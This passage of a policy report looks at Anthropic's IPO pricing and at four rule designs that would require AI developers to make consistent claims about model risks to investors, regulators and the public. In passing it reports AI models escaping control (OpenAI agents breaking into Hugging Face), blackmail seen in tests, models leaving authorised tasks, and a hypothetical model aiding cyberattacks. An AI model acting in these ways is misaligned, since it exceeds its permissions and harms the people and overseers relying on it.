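Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its indicated range. The top of that range would have valued the company at about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame, and the final price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and closed at $97.17, 17% above it. These prices are not enough to conclude that investors did not care about the critics.

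The price is poor evidence for that. Nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the criticism. If it had reduced the company's value by 2%, or $30 billion, the loss would have been too small to distinguish from the first day's price swings. Anthropic also set its price range after Levine's letter, so the range could already have reflected any damage from the letter. The statement came out on the day Anthropic fixed the final price, when investors had only hours to change their orders, and it mostly concerned policies and filings that they could already read.

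A first-day rise is normal because banks tend to price new shares low enough to be sure of selling them. US offerings since 1980 have risen by roughly 19% on average on their first day, according to finance professor Jay Ritter's records. Anthropic's 17% rise was ordinary by that standard, though unusual for so large a company.

The result does not show that reputation helped Anthropic either. Some buyers may have paid more for its shares because they considered it careful. Others may have read the accusation that it was racing to build self-improving AI and concluded that it was likely to win. The share price reflects demand from both groups, so criticism of a company's recklessness could even raise its price.

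Recruitment might be a better measure of Anthropic's reputation. In June, Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that most of the company's fights with the White House had strengthened its safety-first reputation among the engineers it was competing to hire. If the critics have damaged that reputation, more candidates should be turning down its job offers. Anthropic can count those refusals but does not have to publish the number.

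## Designs for a consistency rule, and the objections to them

No US law requires a developer to describe a model consistently to investors, officials and the public. Lawmakers could extend Regulation FD's norm against selective disclosure to claims about AI models' capabilities and risks. They would have to decide whom the rule is for, and how to write it so that developers don't respond by telling everyone less.

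### The case for extending the norm

One argument is that the public bears most of the risk. Chakravorti complained that Anthropic says little in its S-1 about dangers to people other than investors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power because an accident in either industry could do more damage than the industry could pay for. US law has capped what nuclear operators owe after an accident since 1957, and the paper points out that the cap does not limit the harm.

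An AI developer's shareholders similarly can lose no more than their shares are worth. A norm that requires consistent disclosure only to shareholders therefore leaves out people whose losses may be unlimited. Kierans and colleagues want better safety documentation and clearer liability. The inference from their comparison to a ban on selective disclosure is this report's own.

Regulators also depend on what developers tell them. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe an "information deficit" between industry and government, and note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models. They propose that developers report test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses to officials. Some of the group worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal comes partly from industry insiders. They also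 expect some developers to misreport, by accident or on purpose. A regulator that relies only on these reports will struggle to notice false ones, but it could compare them with what the same company told investors, who can sue over falsehoods.

Another argument, original to this report, is that different audiences are good at checking different things. A fund can pay accountants and engineers to examine a claim, while an independent researcher may know that a test is too easy. When Mowshowitz read Anthropic's S-1 closely in thezvi, he could compare its tone with years of the company's public warnings. Other companies' documents also help. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them by Anthropic. Such checking needs no new agency, but it works only when people can see more than one account.

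Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, distinguish the risk of a runaway superintelligence from the risks of a commercial product sold under competitive pressure, and argue that only the commercial risks belong in corporate filings. They have a point about filings, because a company can describe a catastrophe there only as a threat to its own business. But their argument is about where to publish a risk, and it does not justify telling investors one thing about that risk and the public another. The two kinds of risk have also become harder to separate since they wrote. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI lost control of its models and had a commercial problem on the same day.

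### Compatible content, different detail

A rule requiring developers to give every audience the same document would serve most audiences badly. A regulator may need the exact instructions that led a model to write an attack program, but publishing them would help attackers. Investors need to know what a delay will cost, and customers need to know which version of the model they have.

The rule should instead require the accounts to be compatible. Two accounts are compatible if both can be true of the same model at the same time, and if someone who reads the longer one after the shorter one learns more without having to give up a belief that matters to her. Tarnwell could tell the public that its model "left its authorised task in 14 of 1,000 test runs, above our limit of 10" and give the logs only to the regulator, but it could not tell shareholders that the model passed.

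Kolt and colleagues propose a version of this, which they call "differential disclosure". Developers would give governments details of a model's design and training, but give competitors and independent experts only information about risks and safeguards. A developer could also report a dangerous capability to some government agencies and not others.

Requiring compatible claims also avoids most of the subversion problem, in which a developer stops warning its regulator because investors would hear the same warning. A confidential report to officials should only prevent the company from denying its contents to anyone else. It should not automatically trigger full publication.

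### Four designs

| Design | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What stays confidential | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt publication | The company gives an investor a material claim about a model's risks | The SEC | Technical detail, and reports made only to regulators | Regulation FD |
| Reconciliation statement | The company publishes a figure or description that differs from another one of the same thing | The SEC for issuers, state attorneys general for other developers | The underlying data | Regulation G |
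| Certification | A fixed date, such as the end of a quarter, a share sale or a model's release | The SEC and prosecutors | Everything except the certificate | Officers' certificates under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Comparison by regulators | The calendar, or an official's suspicion | The regulators that compare the documents | Everything, unless they bring a case | The SEC's cooperation with the FDA |

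The existing models all come from outside AI. Except where a source is named, the way of adapting them is original here.

### Publishing what investors hear

Under prompt publication, a developer that told an investor about a serious risk from a model would have to tell the public within days. Unlike Regulation FD, the rule would have to cover private companies and disclosures to investors who had signed confidentiality agreements, because otherwise it would miss nearly every funding round.

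Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, have worked out a related scheme, modelled on the SEC's 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. They make five proposals:

- The SEC should publish guidance on which AI events and risks are material.
- Form 8-K, on which listed companies report important events within four business days, should have a separate item for AI incidents.
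- Annual reports should have a standing section on how the company uses and oversees AI, and which suppliers it depends on.
- The SEC should keep bringing cases over exaggerated AI claims.
- Congress should close the exemptions that let very large companies stay private.

To show the need for the second proposal, they collected 7,856 8-K filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. Most concerned deals and finances, and few mentioned safety. A language model rated about two-thirds of the filings as positive in tone. Companies have mostly used the form to announce good news, though this does not prove that they hid incidents, which may have been rare.

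The fifth proposal matters most for OpenAI. Companies used to have to start reporting once they had 500 shareholders. A 2012 law raised that threshold to 2,000, with a lower limit for investors who are not wealthy or expert, and stopped counting staff who receive shares as pay. An investment vehicle with hundreds of backers counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count each backer, and suggest that a company should also have to report once it has raised a set amount privately, for example $1 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026.

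Their incident item would require companies to report only effects on the business, such as an outage or an error that customers need help to fix. A new capability alone would not trigger a report. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a bioweapon, but nobody has used the model yet, the business may suffer no harm. A rule meant to benefit the public would therefore need a second trigger, such as a model exceeding a limit in its developer's own safety framework.

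Developers will object that prompt publication could tip off attackers. The SEC's cybersecurity rule already deals with this by requiring a company to describe an incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but not technical details that would hamper its response. The US Attorney General can also delay publication to protect national security or public safety. An AI developer could likewise publish that a model exceeded its limit for cyber capabilities without naming the software the model can break into.

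**Saying less.** A developer could also avoid publishing a risk by not mentioning it to investors. After Regulation FD, some companies that had guided analysts in private stopped giving guidance to anyone. A developer that wants billions of dollars will find it harder to refuse investors' questions. The second trigger would also apply even if the developer told nobody about the risk.

Kolt and colleagues raise a more difficult version of this objection, that a duty to disclose test results may deter developers from testing rigorously. They suggest protecting companies from liability arising from their reports. That might help if the protection covered only accurate reports, but developers would still have commercial reasons to avoid bad results. Only a law requiring particular tests would fully resolve the objection, and California's SB 53 largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

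### Explaining the difference

Regulation G, in force since March 2003, covers financial figures that a company calculates by its own method instead of standard accounting rules. A company that reports to the SEC and publishes such a figure must also give the closest standard figure and show how the two differ. For a forecast, it must do this as far as it can without unreasonable effort. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) explains that the rule works together with Regulation FD. If an executive privately gives an analyst a profit figure calculated by the company's own method, Regulation FD requires the company to publish it, and Regulation G then requires the company to reconcile it with the standard figure.

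A reconciliation has to explain why two figures for the same company differ. For example, Anthropic recognised $4.59 billion of revenue in 2025 (CNA, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), but its run-rate revenue at the end of that year was $9 billion (Patience, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, 2026). Recognised revenue covers the whole year, while the run rate projects a full year's revenue from the last few weeks. The run rate was higher because Anthropic's sales were far higher in December than in January.

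Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $5 billion by August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. The same outlet's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* gives figures of $2 billion at the end of March and $3 billion around the end of May. If the rate grew steadily between these dates and reached $5 billion at the end of August, we can estimate the year's revenue by multiplying each period's average rate by its share of the year.

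| Period in 2025 | Run rate, start to end | Average | Share of the year | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $1 billion to $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 3/12 | $0.38 billion |
| April–May | $2 billion to $3 billion | $2.5 billion | 2/12 | $0.42 billion |
| June–August | $3 billion to $5 billion | $4 billion | 3/12 | $1.00 billion |
| September–December | $5 billion to $9 billion | $7 billion | 4/12 | $2.33 billion |
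| Total | | | | $4.13 billion |

This rough estimate is 90% of the revenue Anthropic recognised. If the run rate instead reached $5 billion at the start of August, the total rises to about $4.4 billion, and rounding could explain much of the remaining gap. The $4.59 billion and $9 billion figures can therefore both be true. Anthropic could do this calculation exactly from its own books.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion and an adjusted net income of $2.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* attributes $72.4 billion of the difference to a non-cash charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had raised money partly through notes that convert into shares, and the accounting value of what it owed the holders rose with its valuation.

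Regulation G is designed for adjusted profits like this one. Run-rate revenue may fall outside it, because the rule excludes statistics calculated entirely from standard accounting figures. This gap is significant because companies calculate run rates differently. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that some use recent bookings instead of revenue. In May, Willison (2026) quoted a Reuters Breakingviews account of Anthropic's formula that relied on an unnamed source. Readers should be able to find out what a company's headline number means without relying on such a source.

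A larger problem for a reconciliation rule is that AI developers have no equivalent of standard accounting rules. The best substitute is probably the result a developer used when applying its own safety framework, or a test organiser's like-for-like score. Under such a rule, when OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, it would also have had to give the lower Standard score and explain that the model had used different software.

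A reconciliation cannot fix every misleading claim. SEC staff warn in *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) that some figures mislead investors however carefully a company explains its adjustments. Similarly, if an AI developer falsely claims that a model "passed all our internal safety tests", adding a footnote would not make the claim true.

**Uniform vagueness.** If the rule requires developers to reconcile only specific claims, they may replace numbers with adjectives. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes the company's first risk factor, in which Anthropic admits that its models "have in the past behaved" in misaligned ways. This is compatible with all its system cards, but an investor cannot learn from it alone which models did what, or how often. The rule should therefore require a developer that claims a model is safe or has passed its tests to name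 the version, the test, the date, the result and the limit. Developers already have these facts, and a company that makes no safety claim would not have to supply them under this part of the rule.

**Compelled speech.** Developers might also challenge the rule on free-speech grounds, as xAI did with California's training-data law. An earlier SEC rule, which required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", suggests how to draft this one. The label meant free of minerals that financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make companies apply this label to their own products, but it rejected the other challenges to the rule. A reconciliation rule should therefore require a developer to give two figures and the conditions behind each, but not to declare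 that its model is unsafe or its statements inconsistent.

### A named officer

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the procedures for getting important information to them. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison.

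An AI version could require an officer to certify that the company has compared its material claims about each frontier model across audiences, and that the officer knows of no unexplained conflict between them. The main benefit is that someone would have to make the comparison. In the Cruise case, investors could not link GM's chief executive to the relevant data. A certificate would make it harder for an executive to use not having read such data as a defense.

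It would not make convictions easy. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the certification law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body should certify developers' safety practices instead. Its inspectors would be more independent than an officer whose pay depends on the company, but they would need years to learn what she already knows. Certifying safety practices also wouldn't establish consistency, since a developer with good practices can still describe them differently to different people.

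**Honest disagreement.** An officer may reasonably ask how she can certify a single account when her staff disagree about how dangerous a model is. The certificate should cover the company's factual claims, not a single view of the danger, and leave employees free to give their own opinions. If the people responsible for a test disagree about what it shows, the company can report that they disagree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has a formal procedure for staff to record a "differing professional opinion" and get an answer. A developer with a similar procedure could publish its own view and acknowledge serious dissent.

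**Cost to smaller developers.** Checking and certifying claims has fixed costs, which weigh most on small companies. If the work cost $3 million a year, it would take 3% of a developer's revenue of $100 million, but less than 0.01% of the $33 billion in revenue that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. A certification rule could apply only to developers above the revenue threshold that SB 53 uses for its heaviest duties. But a small developer can still build a dangerous model, so it should remain subject to the ban on contradictory claims, which costs little to obey.

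### Regulators who compare documents

The SEC has asked companies before why they told another audience more than they told investors. In the first comment of its *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Climate Change Disclosures* (2021), the SEC notes that a company disclosed more about climate change in its social responsibility report than in its filings, and asks what thought the company gave to including the same kind of information in both. According to PLI's *CorpFin Issues Sample Letter to Companies With Climate Change Comments*, the agency had warned in 2010 that companies might have to include in their filings some of the information they published voluntarily.

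SEC staff could already send Anthropic a similar letter, asking why its S-1 presented blackmail only as something models could do when its system card had reported it in tests. But such a letter has no legal force of its own, and many companies that received the climate version answered that the extra information was not material. Staff would also send one only to a company that told the public more than it told investors, not to one that did the reverse.

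Comparing confidential documents requires cooperation between agencies. In 2004 the SEC and the FDA announced that any FDA employee who suspected a drug company of misleading investors could start a referral to the SEC, and that SEC staff could more easily get technical help and non-public information from the FDA.

A later case shows why this information matters. In May 2012, FDA staff recommended that AVEO Pharmaceuticals run another clinical trial of its kidney cancer drug. The SEC alleged that AVEO told investors about the agency's concerns but left out the recommendation. AVEO then raised about $53 million in a share offering, and in 2016 it paid $4 million to settle without admitting the allegations. The FDA knew what its staff had told AVEO, so the SEC had a reliable account to compare with the company's public statements.

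The cooperation announced in 2004 did not close the gap between what the FDA told drug companies and what the companies published. All the letters in Lurie's study date from after the announcement, and the companies' press releases still left out most of the FDA's objections. This is probably because FDA staff were looking for false statements, and leaving something out is often legal. The FDA's 2025 decision to publish its letters may do more to close the gap.

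For AI, state officials hold the confidential reports and the SEC oversees claims to investors. The two would need an agreement, and perhaps a change in state law, before they could exchange documents. Kolt and colleagues warn that governments may lack the capacity to protect and analyse what developers report. Regulators could start smaller by comparing, once a year, one confidential report from each large developer with its latest filing or fundraising presentation.

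### A failed test during a funding round

Ostrand, a hypothetical private developer, is selling shares to two large investors and 30 smaller ones. In February it writes on its website that its unreleased model "has met every limit in our safety framework", which is true at the time. On 3 March the model helps with a serious cyberattack in 12 of 100 trials; the framework's limit is 5. Ostrand postpones the launch from April to June. The share sale closes on 20 March, and the state regulator receives a confidential report in April, but the website still carries the February statement.

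| Design | If Ostrand tells the two large investors on 4 March | If Ostrand tells no investor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt publication | It must publish the failed test and the new launch date within days | It need not publish anything, unless exceeding a limit is also a trigger |
| Reconciliation statement | Once the failure is public, it must explain why the website says otherwise | It need not explain anything, because only one account exists |
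| Certification before a share sale | An officer must correct the website before she can honestly sign | The same |
| Comparison by regulators | Officials may find the conflict in April or later | The same |

Prompt publication works best when Ostrand has already told someone the result. Without it, the two large investors could negotiate a lower price or withdraw while the other 30 paid for a model they thought had passed. The public would learn the result and the limit, and the regulator would receive the attack method in confidence.

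If Ostrand stays silent, certification is the only one of the four designs likely to reveal the failure before the sale closes, and it works only if the certifying officer asks the testers what they found. The threat of a later comparison by regulators gives the officer a reason to ask. That comparison would come too late for the investors, but it may still be in time for the public because the model has not yet launched.

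The reconciliation statement adds the least here, because the website's claim is out of date and a short correction would fix it. The statement would be more useful if Ostrand announced in June that the model now helps in only 3 of 100 trials. Readers would then need to know whether the engineers had made the model safer or the testers had switched to an easier test.

Under a combined rule, the failed limit would therefore trigger publication, whether or not any investor had heard about it, and an officer would have to certify the company's claims before each share sale and each release. Regulators would check a sample. Most of this would require new legislation for a private company like Ostrand, but the SEC could start questioning listed developers under its existing powers.
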